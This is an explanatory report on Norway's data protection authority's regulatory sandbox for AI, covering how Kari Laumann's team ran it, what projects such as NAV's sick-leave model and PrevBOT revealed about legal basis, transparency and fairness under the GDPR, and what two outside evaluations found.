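# Norway's AI sandbox: the lessons Kari Laumann and Datatilsynet drew, and what evaluators found

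## Kari Laumann and how the sandbox works

Kari Laumann, a social scientist, led the development of the regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence (AI) at Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, which both enforces privacy law and gives guidance on it. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with selected organisations on a new product for a limited time. The idea comes from finance, where regulators in several countries have let firms test new services on a small number of customers under close supervision. Datatilsynet opened its sandbox in autumn 2020 and began work with the first four participants in March 2021. Participants get free advice on privacy law and, in exchange, agree to let Datatilsynet publish the reasoning behind that advice.

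The law in question is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU regulation that Norway, which is outside the EU, has applied since 20 July 2018 through its own Personal Data Act, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Data Protected Norway*. Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a task laid down in law. An organisation must identify that basis before it collects the data, and without one the use is unlawful, as Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023) explain in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, the evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. A public body that relies on a public task also needs a provision of national law to support it, called a supplementary legal basis.

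Two further GDPR principles, transparency and fairness, recur in the projects. Transparency requires organisations to tell people, in terms they understand, how their data is used and what an AI system does with it. In Datatilsynet's framework for the sandbox, which DataEthics.eu's *Sandbox For Responsible Artificial Intelligence* summarises in English, this includes telling people when a machine made or supported a decision about them and explaining the outcome. Fairness requires organisations not to use data in ways that are unjust to the people concerned. With AI, the main worry is that a model works less well for some groups or discriminates against them.

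### Laumann's career and her case for a sandbox

Laumann came to AI from technology policy. From 2006 to 2013 she was a senior project manager at the Norwegian Board of Technology, where she advised Parliament on the effects of new technology. She also spent two years in Bangkok as a vice president of the telecoms group Telenor, responsible for privacy in its Asian businesses. At Datatilsynet she led work on a report about AI and privacy, published in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect in Norway. These details come from *Kari Laumann*, an online profile from her time as the sandbox's project manager.

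The OECD's undated profile of her, also titled *Kari Laumann*, states that she led the work to build the sandbox in 2020 and describes her as acting head of Datatilsynet's department for research, analysis and politics. Two speaker pages titled *Ms. Kari Laumann*, for conferences in April 2022 and June 2024, list her as head of the Technology and Analysis Division. It is unclear whether she still holds that post in late 2026.

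Officials told Paul and Åm (2025), for the case study *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, that Datatilsynet began lobbying for a sandbox some years before the government promised one, partly because of a visit to its British counterpart. The government promised a regulatory sandbox for AI in the area of data protection in the *Introduction and summary* of its national AI strategy of January 2020. The strategy's chapter *Trustworthy AI* set out the government's aim for Norway to lead in AI that respects individual rights and freedoms.

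The sandbox was partly a response to companies' fear of breaking the rules. Paul Chaffey, then a state secretary, argued in a talk in November 2020 that complicated rules and strict sanctions can hold back innovation, and he described the sandbox as a safe room for testing and learning. His slides, Chaffey (2020), *Regulatoriske sandkasser som virkemiddel for innovasjon*, do not explain how rules hold back innovation. A likely explanation is that a company may drop a lawful project if it cannot tell how the GDPR applies and risks a heavy fine for guessing wrong.

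According to Stenstadvold and colleagues, the strategy listed benefits for organisations, the authorities and the public. Organisations would understand the rules better and move from development to rollout sooner, and their finished products would serve as models for others. The authorities would learn about new technology early enough to spot risks and write guidance, and could identify industries that needed their own codes of conduct. The public would benefit because development took place within responsible limits.

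Laumann gave her own version a week after Chaffey's talk, at a forum of the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. Her slides, Laumann (2020), *Hvorfor en sandkasse om personvern og KI?*, give the overall aim as stimulating innovation in ethical and responsible AI, and one slide sums this up as "privacy plus innovation equals true". For organisations, she added a benefit that the strategy didn't list, the chance to find weaknesses early in a project, which she called privacy by design in practice. Privacy by design means building data protection into a product from the start. Datatilsynet was to gain knowledge of AI systems and turn its experience into guidance. For the public, she stressed trust and new services that still protect privacy. Her list of gains does not include the faster rollout that the strategy had promised.

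By mid-2021, when the first projects were running, Laumann described the need more narrowly. She told the newsletter Emerging Tech Brew that the rules and a good deal of general guidance already existed, but "people are asking for examples", which she thought the sandbox could provide. In the same article, *To regulate AI, try playing in a sandbox*, the researcher Rashida Richardson of Rutgers Law School said a weakness of the format is that it does not scale. Even a regulator with Norway's resources could work closely with only four organisations. If that is right, most of the sandbox's value has to come from what others can learn from those four, and several parts of the scheme's design reflect this.

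### Who paid for it

Additional grants in the state budget funded the sandbox, with NOK 3.0 million in 2020, 9.0 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022. The ministry responsible for local government paid the whole sum in the first year. From 2021 it contributed 4 million a year, and the ministries for labour, health, education, trade and transport added about a million each. For comparison, Datatilsynet's total allocation in 2022 was about NOK 71 million, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*. Laumann told Tech Brew that the 2021 budget's uses included salaries, administration, marketing and communications, and she counted two and a half years of guaranteed funding among the reasons the project could succeed.

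The ministries attached few conditions. Their representatives told Stenstadvold and colleagues that they held back on purpose, because Datatilsynet must be free of political direction, and that they knew little about the sandbox method. The ministries did require Datatilsynet to report which projects it took in and why, what benefit it expected from them, and roughly what resources each one used. Datatilsynet therefore largely chose its own working method, described below, and borrowed much of it from the British authority.

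### One project from application to exit report

Organisations apply in writing, and an internal committee drawn from several disciplines then talks to every applicant. The project must use AI or relate to it in some other way, whether the applicant builds the system or buys it ready-made. It must benefit individuals or society, and the applicant must stand to gain from taking part. The applicant must also fall under Datatilsynet's authority. Laumann had described this condition more loosely in her slides, as a connection to Norway.

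Many projects could pass those tests, so how Datatilsynet chooses among them matters more. It looks for questions where it is unclear how to interpret the law and where an answer would also help other organisations. One official described the principle to Paul and Åm as "helping many by helping one". A question that concerns only one company calls for ordinary guidance. Datatilsynet also wants a mix of small and large participants from the private and public sectors.

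An outside reference group helps judge each project's benefit to society. Its members come from Innovation Norway, which supports business development; the research institute Norsk Regnesentral; the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud; and Tekna, a union for graduates in science and technology. The group only advises, and Datatilsynet's management makes the final choice. Paul and Åm point out that the public cannot fully see how the internal committee defines relevance to society. The complaint is fair, because the choice of projects determines which legal questions get a public answer.

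Each participant then draws up a project plan with Datatilsynet, setting out what guidance it needs and how the two sides will prepare and carry it out. They usually spend the first meeting narrowing down the questions. A project manager from Datatilsynet spends about half their working time on the project, normally with two colleagues, who may be lawyers, technologists or social scientists. The framework provides for three to five workshops over three to six months.

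Secure Practice, an information security start-up, went through this in the first round. It wanted to build a service that profiles a client's employees by the security risk they pose and offers them training to match. Its chief executive, Erlend Andreas Gjære, described the process to Tech Brew. The first workshop dealt with what data a client may collect about its employees, and the second with Secure Practice's role as a data processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. In the third, the two sides worked on a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks that a planned use of data poses to people. The fourth covered how to explain the data collection to clients and employees. Between workshops, a Datatilsynet lawyer helped the company prepare, and all four participants in the round met for two joint sessions, on anonymisation and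 on machine learning. Secure Practice meanwhile built a simpler version of the tool without profiling, so that it could launch the full one quickly after leaving the sandbox.

A project ends with an exit report. Datatilsynet has the main responsibility for it and starts writing while the workshops are still going on. After the last activity, the report goes through an approval round that also includes the reference group. Secure Practice expected to finish in September 2021, and Datatilsynet's list, *Reports from the sandbox projects*, dates its exit report 8 March 2022.

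Datatilsynet also chose to publish its reasoning in the reports, as well as its conclusions. Before the first round it consulted more than sixty organisations, from banks and hospitals to trade unions and the police. According to its slides from February 2021, included in Arkivverket's *Hva og hvorfor regulatoriske sandkasser*, they asked it to share its assessments and the process behind them along with the results, and to show with real cases how to do things in practice. Ministry representatives told Stenstadvold and colleagues that a place in the sandbox should not give a company an advantage over its competitors. Publishing the results reduces that advantage but cannot remove it, since only the participant has had months of access to the regulator's staff.

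Datatilsynet followed this procedure during the trial years. According to its annual report for 2025, it has since developed a way to admit projects continuously and report their findings faster.

### What the sandbox does not offer

Some other Norwegian experiments have involved permits or exemptions. Chaffey counted more than forty permits for trials of self-driving vehicles, under rules that lawmakers had adapted to testing. Arkivverket, the national archives, reported that in a pilot for its own sandbox, the cultural agency Kulturtanken received an exemption from a rule on record-keeping systems. Datatilsynet has no power to grant exemptions from privacy law in its sandbox, so a use of data that would otherwise be unlawful remains unlawful there.

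Datatilsynet does not approve the product either. According to all the exit reports that Paul and Åm examined, the recommendations are guidance, not an enforcement decision. Participants may disregard the advice, and they remain responsible for obeying the law either way. A company leaves the sandbox with a well-argued and valuable opinion from the regulator's staff, but no certificate.

Datatilsynet does not provide a technical test platform either. It mostly offers conversation, although Laumann's slides defined a regulatory sandbox in general terms as a controlled test environment. Under the sandbox's framework, AI should be lawful, ethical and secure, but Paul and Åm found that the projects kept to legal questions and left aside broader ones such as AI's carbon footprint or structural discrimination.

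Sandbox participants are not exempt from the law, but Datatilsynet does not intend to take corrective measures against them while they take part, as Dresner and Linkomies reported in *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications*. Corrective measures are the GDPR's sanctions, such as fines and bans on using data. Datatilsynet can still enforce the law against a participant at any time, and its officials told Paul and Åm that it would share no responsibility for a participant's breaches.

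The assurance still has a practical purpose. One official said that discussions in the sandbox sometimes reveal that work already done on an AI system conflicts with the GDPR, and that participants will speak openly about such conflicts only if they trust the regulator. Paul and Åm also see a risk in this, because a regulator that depends on participants' trust has a reason to tone down its legal concerns in public.

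## What the projects showed about legal basis, transparency and fairness

Datatilsynet's English-language list of exit reports covers seventeen projects, starting in early 2022 with one from NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration. Questions about legal basis, transparency and fairness come up in many of them. Datatilsynet deliberately chose cases where the law was unclear, so the reports don't show how common such problems are in AI projects generally. Most of the systems discussed below were still plans or prototypes, and the reports therefore contain more advice on how systems should work than evidence of how they worked in practice.

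Datatilsynet can also change its advice. In its report on Microsoft's Copilot assistant at the university NTNU, Datatilsynet (2024) told readers of the PDF to treat the website text as the current version, because the technology and the law keep developing. It issued the reports in its own name, so their conclusions are the authority's, not Laumann's.

### Legal basis

NAV's project, which NAV says ran from spring to autumn 2021, shows the problem most clearly. In week 26 of a person's sick leave, NAV must hold a "dialogue meeting" with that person, the employer and whoever certified the leave, usually a doctor, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary.

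NAV has to decide in week 17, so it must judge about two months ahead whether the person will be back at work. It suspected it was calling many people to meetings they did not need, so it built a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases, to predict how long each person's sick leave would last. An adviser would see the prediction and then decide.

NAV entered the sandbox with a tool that was almost ready for use and its own thorough legal analysis. Datatilsynet's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), treats training the model and using it as separate uses of personal data. Using the model means running one person's data through it for a decision that the law already requires NAV to make about that person. To train it, NAV has to process the records of many people who are no longer on sick leave, to help with decisions about someone else.

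NAV relied on the GDPR's ground for public tasks and, because the model used health data, on another for social security. Both require a supplementary legal basis. The national provision must prevent arbitrary use and be clear enough for people to foresee what the authorities may do with their data, but it does not have to name the exact use. The more intrusive the use, the clearer the provision should be.

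For a legal basis, NAV pointed mainly to three provisions: the National Insurance Act's rule on dialogue meetings, the same act's general power to collect information, and the Public Administration Act's requirement that an agency inform itself as well as possible before it decides a case. NAV argued that it needed no special permission for its method of reaching a decision, as long as the method was proportionate. It considered whether the model would intrude more on the person than the existing procedure did, and whether it needed that much data. NAV concluded that the model was necessary and proportionate, and Datatilsynet agreed that NAV could have a legal basis for using it.

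Datatilsynet was much more sceptical about training. On a natural reading, rules about deciding one person's case do not cover the records of everyone previously on sick leave. Those records included diagnoses, sick-leave histories and free text from medical certificates, so training needed an especially clear legal provision. The provisions NAV relied on were not clear enough that it could use former users' information to develop AI.

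NAV could use the model only if it also had a legal basis for developing it, so the favourable answer on use was not enough. Slides published by Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, describe a "Catch-22" in which NAV had a legal basis for using machine-learning models but none for training them. The exit report is more cautious, calling the basis for training uncertain in its summary and doubtful in its main text. The cautious wording is more accurate, since Datatilsynet was only giving guidance.

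To close the gap, a new law or regulation would have to allow NAV to use former users' data to develop AI, specify how, and set limits. Datatilsynet also saw a democratic benefit in legislation, because a bill goes through inquiry and public consultation. It thought the problem went well beyond NAV, since few laws on public bodies' use of personal data are written to allow machine learning. According to the Digdir slides, the project provided a basis for legislative work. It is unclear whether NAV ever put the model into use.

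The Norwegian Police University College had the opposite problem. Its research project, PrevBOT, aimed to train a model on chat logs from criminal cases in which the courts had found grooming, where an adult builds contact with a child to abuse them. The finished tool would scan the open internet and flag conversations so that the police could step in before any abuse happened.

Datatilsynet's 2024 project summary, *The Norwegian Police University College*, described how the college could lawfully do the research. It left open whether the police could lawfully use the resulting tool, which would also analyse the conversations of random people online. Datatilsynet warned that permission to do the research might be of little value if using the tool turned out to be unlawful. It also expected pressure to turn the preventive tool into one that gathers evidence against offenders. It advised the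 college to decide early which uses it considered unacceptable and to work against them during development.

NAV could probably use its model legally, but it might not be allowed to train it. The police college could train a model, but the police might not be allowed to use it. An organisation therefore has to check the legal basis for both training and use before it spends much money on either.

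In a later consultation paper, the Ministry of Justice and Public Security proposed rules that give an idea of what a law on training could contain, although they concern police data and do not appear to stem from PrevBOT. The police could use real data to test and develop information systems only if using anonymous or synthetic data would make the purpose impossible or disproportionately difficult to achieve. They could not use certain kinds of information. The body responsible for the data would have to approve its use, and some projects would require discussions with Datatilsynet beforehand.

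In its annual report for 2025, Datatilsynet welcomed the idea of regulating this by law. But it said it was unclear whether the Personal Data Act or the law on police records would apply, and it asked for adequate controls, especially on data from covert surveillance. The government has since submitted a bill on the subject to Parliament.

The hospital trust Helse Bergen wanted a model much like NAV's, to identify patients at risk of rapid readmission so that staff could follow them up. Datatilsynet and the trust explored how such a tool could be designed to comply with the law. The software company Simplifai and the energy and water directorate NVE asked whether public bodies may use machine learning to record and archive e-mails. Like NAV's project, this one ended with a call for legislation, and Datatilsynet's summary includes a recommendation for a new archive law to regulate the practice.

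Legal basis was still an issue at the end of 2024. According to DataGuidance's *Norway* (2024), the 11 December exit report on LawAi, an AI tool from the company Juridisk ABC, discussed which legal bases were relevant. A private company does not normally rely on a public task, so it may not need a supplementary legal basis, but it still has to find a legal basis that applies.

In October 2026 Datatilsynet gave three municipalities a more encouraging answer, concluding in a report that Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in child welfare, according to *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (Blom, 2026) in the newspaper Kommunal Rapport. It is not clear that this was a sandbox project. The conclusion is still notable because child welfare involves very sensitive data. But it concerns the use of AI, which was also the easier half of NAV's question, and does not show that a municipality could train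 a model on old child-welfare cases.

### Transparency

NAV had two main groups to inform: people on sick leave and the several thousand employees who advise them. It planned to tell people on sick leave in advance that they could object to the prediction, how it had built the model, and which variables the model used. It was also considering showing each person the main factors that lengthened or shortened their predicted leave.

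The GDPR gives people a right to relevant information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions, but it does not clearly require an explanation of the individual result, which only the non-binding preamble mentions. The stricter rules for fully automated decisions did not apply to NAV's model, because an adviser would make the final decision. Datatilsynet still argued for as meaningful an explanation as possible, partly because NAV has so much more power than the people who depend on it. It did not think that NAV necessarily had to publish the source code.

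Advisers needed explanations they could use in a busy working day. An early design showed them three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, next to the views of the employer and the sick person on whether a meeting was needed. NAV could not show how each of a hundred variables had contributed to a prediction, so it had to group them and leave some out. A simpler explanation is easier to use but less exact. Datatilsynet also warned that, over time, explanations may come to look standardised and give advisers little guidance.

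The explanations also mattered legally. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. That involvement has to be real. An overworked adviser who finds that the model is usually right may start to accept every recommendation, and a new employee may not dare to overrule it. Datatilsynet called this "snikautomatisering", or automation by stealth. It recommended training, clear instructions and routines for detecting whether decisions had become automatic in practice. It also saw the opposite risk, that advisers would distrust the model and ignore it.

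NAV hoped eventually to automate fully the decision on whether to call a person on sick leave to a meeting. Datatilsynet's analysis depended on the outcome of that decision. A person called to a meeting must attend and can, in the worst case, lose sickness benefit by staying away, so the prohibition on fully automated decisions could apply. A decision not to hold a meeting creates no duty, and the person can still ask for one. Automating that decision might therefore be lawful if people can use this right in practice. Datatilsynet noted that not everyone on sick leave would have the resources to do so. This reservation is serious because those least able to ask may be among those who most need the meeting.

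Ruter, the public transport company in the Oslo area, planned to use AI in its travel app. According to Datatilsynet, the project dealt with how Ruter could be open with passengers about what the app would do with personal data. Ruter raised the question during planning, when it could still change the design as well as the wording of a privacy notice.

Secure Practice, the security start-up, faced a more delicate situation because it would profile its customers' employees, not the customers themselves. Those employees have an interest in knowing what data the service collects and what their employer will learn from it. An explanation that satisfies the employer may leave out what the employees most need to know.

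After the sandbox, Secure Practice received full marks in an assessment of its project's relevance and benefit to the EU, partly because of the questions it had worked through with Datatilsynet, according to the Digdir slides. Its chief executive said the sandbox had enabled the company to offer its product across Europe. This is good evidence that taking part helped the company, but it doesn't show that employees understood or accepted the profiling.

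In March 2023 Datatilsynet published *How to succeed with transparency*, a report that gives experience-based advice on communicating about AI. It starts from the law, because the duty of transparency applies as soon as an organisation uses AI with personal data. But Datatilsynet also treated transparency as a matter of ethics, technology, communication and design. A purely legal approach would be too narrow. In NAV's project, for example, a correct privacy notice could have met the formal requirements and still left NAV's advisers unable to judge a prediction.

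The police college wanted to build PrevBOT on a Tsetlin machine, a fairly new machine-learning method, because this should make it easier to see why the tool reached a conclusion than a neural network would. Others had already shown that each planned feature was possible in neural networks, but the college did not yet know whether it could transfer the features to a Tsetlin machine and combine them. Datatilsynet was generally hopeful, but its assessment was theoretical, because it had not seen such a machine working in practice.

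### Fairness

Akershus University Hospital (Ahus) used the sandbox to examine bias in an algorithm it was developing to predict heart failure and support clinical decisions. Datatilsynet and the hospital worked with the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to examine whether such an algorithm could discriminate, and whether diagnosing one type of patient better than others is a sign of injustice. Their report came out in February 2023, while the tool was still under development.

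NAV had already developed methods for testing its own model. Bias can enter through the data an organisation collects, the variables it selects, the type of model it chooses or the way it uses the model. NAV concentrated on the results, comparing how the model treated different groups relative to each other rather than against a fixed standard. It acknowledged that this would not catch every kind of unfairness.

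NAV also had to decide which kind of mistake was worse. It considered holding an unnecessary meeting less serious than skipping a necessary one, because the law requires the meeting unless an exception applies.

An accurate prediction can still lead to a poor decision. Datatilsynet gave the example of pregnant women, who may have long absences yet clearly not need a dialogue meeting, so the expected length of absence is the wrong measure for them. It also pointed out that comparing groups can miss harm to individuals, because a rare combination of factors may have very bad effects on a few people without showing up in any group's results.

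NAV also had to choose which groups to compare, since it could not test them all. It used categories such as gender, age and diagnosis, which have a firm basis in Norwegian equality law. Other groups came up in discussions that included the Ombud, such as people with addictions, caring responsibilities or low economic status. Some people may also be at a particular disadvantage because they belong to several groups at once.

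These tests conflict with privacy, because NAV cannot check whether the model treats a group worse unless it knows who belongs to that group. Information already in the model, such as diagnoses, is part of the basis for the decision anyway. For other information, NAV would have to bring in new and possibly sensitive data just for the test, and assess again whether the use is lawful. People on sick leave may also reasonably expect NAV not to use information that has nothing to do with whether they need a meeting.

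Anonymised or synthetic data might be a solution, but the participants did not explore this in depth. Synthetic data would help only if it reproduced the real differences between groups. Datatilsynet concluded that there may be no fully satisfactory answer.

The stakes in NAV's case were fairly low. Datatilsynet thought that unequal treatment over a meeting might not legally be discrimination, but that the answer would probably be different for a model used to decide benefits, where the consequences are larger. It also warned against assuming that human decisions are fairer, because advisers discriminate too. But a biased model can repeat the same unfairness across the whole country, while advisers differ from one another.

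The model would also make unfairness measurable. Advisers at NAV's offices make thousands of assessments every day, and nobody can say how many are unfair. Once NAV could measure unfairness, it would have to decide how much to accept. Datatilsynet doubted that Norwegian equality law allows for an acceptable percentage. It expected that equality ombuds in Norway and elsewhere in Europe would eventually have to judge whether the advisers or the model discriminated more in practice.

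## What two outside evaluations found

Two outside evaluations looked into whether the sandbox was useful. Stenstadvold and colleagues completed theirs in May 2023, when ten projects had finished and two had just begun. *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* ("Both watchdog and guide dog?", 2024) covers Datatilsynet as a whole and gives the sandbox only a few pages. The Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ) produced it for the ministry that oversees Datatilsynet.

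### How strong the evidence is

Stenstadvold and colleagues relied on documents and 25 interviews or written replies. Two were with Datatilsynet's staff and managers, six with project participants, thirteen with outside experts and organisations, and four with ministries. A computer scientist at the University of Agder and a lawyer at Deloitte assisted them. The university was also a partner in PrevBOT, one of the two projects that had just begun.

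The consultants wanted to know whether the sandbox had effects that would not have occurred without it. They could not settle this because they had no comparison group of similar organisations that had not used the sandbox, so they had to ask participants what they thought they would have done otherwise. Datatilsynet commissioned the study and set its questions, and the study did not cover cost-effectiveness. It is therefore good evidence of what participants valued, but not of whether the money would have done more good in ordinary guidance. It also came too late to influence the decision to keep the sandbox, since the government had proposed permanent funding in autumn 2022.

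DFØ held 23 interviews inside Datatilsynet and used 15 outside informants. Datatilsynet chose the internal interviewees in consultation with DFØ. The outside informants came mainly from public bodies and trade associations, and included none of the start-ups that had been through the sandbox. Laumann is listed as an interviewee, but DFØ anonymised the answers from Datatilsynet's staff, so readers can't tell which views were hers. DFØ also drew on the first evaluation, so where the two agree, the second adds some support but is not an independent check.

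### What participants gained

All the participants Stenstadvold and colleagues interviewed thought they had learned a lot and that the project had met their needs. They had come with a specific question and left with an answer or a method. Several mentioned the help they got with data protection impact assessments. One large organisation, which had known from the start that its project was ambitious, estimated that it had got 80 to 90 per cent of the way to its goal.

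Participants also liked being challenged. AI developers can stop seeing other ways of doing things, so it helped when Datatilsynet asked why they had chosen one approach over another. One participant came to see that it had to explain its technology properly to caseworkers and end users. Another learned which system architecture would keep it from taking on too large a role under the GDPR.

Small companies had the least legal expertise of their own. One participant said that developing a product in a legal grey area would have been very risky without the sandbox, but that it could now launch the product and approach customers because it knew the risks and its own responsibilities. Another said the answers it got about transparency had allowed it to develop AI decision-support tools in many other areas.

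The consultants concluded that participants could hardly have got the same benefits elsewhere. Some participants thought lawyers could have done part of the legal analysis, but a law firm would probably not have put them in touch with other projects facing the same problems. These participants also felt Datatilsynet's assessments carried more weight than other legal advice, partly because there was so little case law. Datatilsynet's involvement also attracted outside experts and gave participants a reason to set aside time for the work.

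This conclusion is convincing about the weight of the advice, because no law firm can speak for the regulator. It is less certain about the other benefits, because participants had good reason to be pleased. They had received free help that most applicants did not get, and several private companies also welcomed the publicity.

### Thin technical expertise and slow approval

Participants most often wished for more technical expertise. One participant found the balance between law and technology disproportionate. The consultants agreed that Datatilsynet could not match some participants' technical knowledge or give adequate technical advice to those who lacked such knowledge.

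Datatilsynet's staff largely accepted the criticism. They told the consultants that people sometimes assume a project must get the law right first, and then overlook technical solutions to a legal problem. The company Finterai's project offers a possible example. Banks have to detect money laundering, but each bank sees too few criminal transactions to do so reliably, and banks cannot simply share customers' data. Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. The consultants cited this method as one reason the sandbox needed more technologists, on staff or from outside.

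A year later, people inside Datatilsynet gave DFØ a more favourable account. They considered the agency's technical expertise good but vulnerable, because technologists are hard to recruit and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. At the time, eight people worked on technological questions, six of them with a technical education. Both accounts may be right, since a small group can be skilled and still have too little time for each project.

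Participants in the first round had also expected a more finished method. Some projects did their main work in the workshops, while others exchanged written drafts and used the workshops to present the results. Datatilsynet replied that the sandbox was an experiment and that it had not worked everything out in advance. The consultants thought Datatilsynet should have made this clearer at the time. Participants in later rounds had fewer complaints about the method.

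Participants and staff agreed that Datatilsynet took too long to approve the exit reports. Stenstadvold and colleagues mention the outside reference group's review and Datatilsynet's own processing. According to DFØ, a likely cause is that sandbox reports were among the many documents the head of the legal department had to approve, along with all major cases and every case sent to the appeals board. Some employees thought this chain of approval was too long.

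### Who else learned from the projects

Datatilsynet's staff told Stenstadvold and colleagues that unless Datatilsynet shared the lessons from the few participants effectively with others, it would in practice only be offering free consultancy.

The newsletter grew from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, and the podcast episodes mostly had between 600 and 800 listeners. Small firms could follow the material because it was in plain language. But several outside experts thought it mainly reached "menigheten" (the congregation), meaning people who already followed Datatilsynet. Researchers and students were largely missing from the audience, although they develop much of the technology. Large technology companies were also hard to reach, partly because some prefer to avoid personal data altogether.

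The exit reports varied in quality. Some gave developers solid technical advice, while others described the technical problem without going far into it. The legal analysis contained few references to earlier decisions or to guidance from other regulators and the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether an answer follows established practice or is Datatilsynet's own interpretation, which is a serious weakness for a company that wants to rely on the answer.

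Staff answered that the exit reports were not their main way of spreading expertise. The consultants praised the report on transparency, which drew on several projects, and asked for more like it. They also recommended adding an index of recurring topics, writing reports at two levels of difficulty, and testing the reports on their intended users. Technical material drew some interest. A recording of a webinar on federated learning had 436 views, the most of any recording on the consultants' list.

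Datatilsynet counted its activities but did little to measure their effects. The consultants could not make up for this because they had only the impressions of outside experts, participants and one informant from an organisation that could have taken part but had not. Views and subscriptions show that people came across the material, but nobody knows how many organisations changed a product or a decision because of an exit report.

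The projects could also lead to changes in the law. One participant said that talking to Datatilsynet had made its need for new rules clearer internally, and after another project Datatilsynet gave input on a regulation. But an outside expert knew of a project that had stopped because of rules that belonged to another ministry and were outside Datatilsynet's authority. The expert suggested contacting the responsible body at the start of such projects and sending it the final report. The consultants recommended that Datatilsynet consider how to follow up legal problems during and after a project.

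### Why applications fell

The first round, in January 2021, attracted 25 applications. The number fell to 21 that September, 11 in March 2022 and 6 in February 2023. Of the 63 applications, 41 came from the private sector and 22 from the public sector. Health was the largest field with 19, followed by finance with 11.

Datatilsynet attributed the decline to advertising less widely and being more specific about the projects it wanted. The consultants also thought weaker marketing might be to blame. Only nine people followed the online information meeting for applicants in January 2023. But the consultants also reported similar declines at other European sandboxes, which suggests that Norwegian advertising was not the only cause.

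Another explanation is that early applicants had misunderstood the offer. Many applications in the first rounds concerned the legal basis for using data rather than the subjects Datatilsynet wanted to explore. Some interviewees thought the name "regulatory sandbox" gave organisations little idea of what they would get. But when many applicants ask about the same thing, it also shows that they need help with it. Datatilsynet responded by developing an online course on legal basis with Digital Norway, which helps companies digitalise. The course was probably a better way to answer common questions than months of individual guidance.

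The consultants did not see fewer applications as a problem in itself, as long as the projects raised well-defined questions that mattered to others. But with only six to choose from, Datatilsynet would struggle to find a good mix of sectors, organisations and privacy issues. They recommended that it try to attract more applications or seek out suitable projects itself. It could also choose priority areas, as the British authority does. They thought the sandbox's wider mandate might also help.

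### Demand for more practical guidance

Organisations still needed more guidance, even though applications had fallen. Many of DFØ's outside informants found Datatilsynet easy to reach but its advice too general. They wanted it to tell them what they could do, as well as what the law prohibited. Many mentioned the sandbox as a form of guidance Datatilsynet should use more.

Datatilsynet had heard much the same in its own consultation, Project Kvist, in 2023. "Kvist" means twig, and the project was meant to move from the safe trunk, the rules, out to the twigs, where people have to apply them. Datatilsynet held 13 meetings and invited 160 public and private organisations to contribute. According to DFØ, small and medium-sized organisations mainly wanted examples, templates and checklists, while large ones wanted detailed guidance on selected topics, as in the sandbox. Many organisations also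 wanted Datatilsynet to get involved early with new technologies.

This helps explain why applications fell while interest in guidance was high. A small company may need a checklist next week but lack the staff or a suitable project for several months of workshops, so more sandbox places would not help it much. DFØ recommended using a simpler form of the same approach for other questions, since the full version takes a lot of resources and directly benefits few organisations.

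Some informants wanted the sandbox to challenge the rules more and allow "more real trials". One person who had worked closely with Datatilsynet for years complained that the sandbox left little room to experiment, and suggested special legislation for experiments. This criticism concerns the scheme's legal limits more than how Datatilsynet runs it, and only politicians could change those limits.

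### The cost to ordinary casework

Line Coll, who became director in August 2022, called the sandbox a success in her foreword to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2022*. She acknowledged that devoting the equivalent of about five full-time posts to it was a lot for an authority with around sixty, but considered it a good use of resources.

Most of Laumann's staff who spoke to DFØ thought it useful to take part in the sandbox, but some objected that it made other cases take longer. Others wanted to use its methods more widely. One said that many ordinary guidance meetings already worked in the same way, but with fewer resources.

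The separate grants should have eased the conflict. In 2022 they paid for a project manager, a communications adviser and five temporary employees who covered for colleagues working in the sandbox. But Stenstadvold and colleagues point out that the people being replaced were often very experienced, and a temporary employee may not be able to do the same job.

People who complained to Datatilsynet in 2023 waited about a year for a decision, compared with 85 days in Denmark and 101 in Sweden. DFØ called the Norwegian wait unacceptable. The sandbox is unlikely to have been the main cause. The number of cases had risen from 1,374 in 2015 to 4,204 in 2023, and the appeals board had ruled that Datatilsynet must make a formal decision on every complaint about a breach. DFØ also criticised weak management and poor digital systems. Datatilsynet did not record how much time it spent on most types of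 work, so nobody could show how much the sandbox had delayed other cases.

### Guiding and enforcing

The sandbox requires Datatilsynet's employees to explore solutions with organisations that their colleagues may later have to inspect. Staff told Stenstadvold and colleagues that this could be a difficult change for people who normally carry out inspections. Some lawyers did not want to give advice unless they were completely certain. Project managers had to run the process and lead the professional discussion at the same time, and some were clearly against doing it again. The consultants suggested using permanent, experienced project managers so that the specialists could concentrate on the subject matter.

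DFØ found little concern inside Datatilsynet about combining the two roles. Staff said they learned from inspections where organisations needed guidance. KS, the association of local authorities, praised a large inspection of municipalities in 2023 for the guidance that came with it.

Some private companies were reluctant to contact Datatilsynet because they did not know how it might use what they said. A sandbox participant had told the consultants much the same about larger companies. In an official report in 2022, the Privacy Commission had suggested that Datatilsynet organise itself so that asking for guidance could not lead to an inspection based on the same information. DFØ disagreed because it thought a strict separation would waste expertise and keep each side from learning from the other. It recommended instead that employees be clear about which role they are in.

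DFØ's argument about expertise is reasonable for an authority with about sixty employees. It is less reassuring for companies that stay away, and neither evaluation gives much idea of how many there are. DFØ also wanted staff to give firmer advice, but to word it so that it would not limit them in later inspections. These aims conflict, because companies get less certainty the more discretion Datatilsynet keeps.

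### What Datatilsynet learned and changed

In its annual report for 2022, Datatilsynet ranked itself among the leading data protection authorities in this field. It said that its staff could now give practical advice on AI and that the sandbox had helped it extend its inspection methods to algorithms. It also found the third round easier to run because earlier exit reports had dealt with the basic questions.

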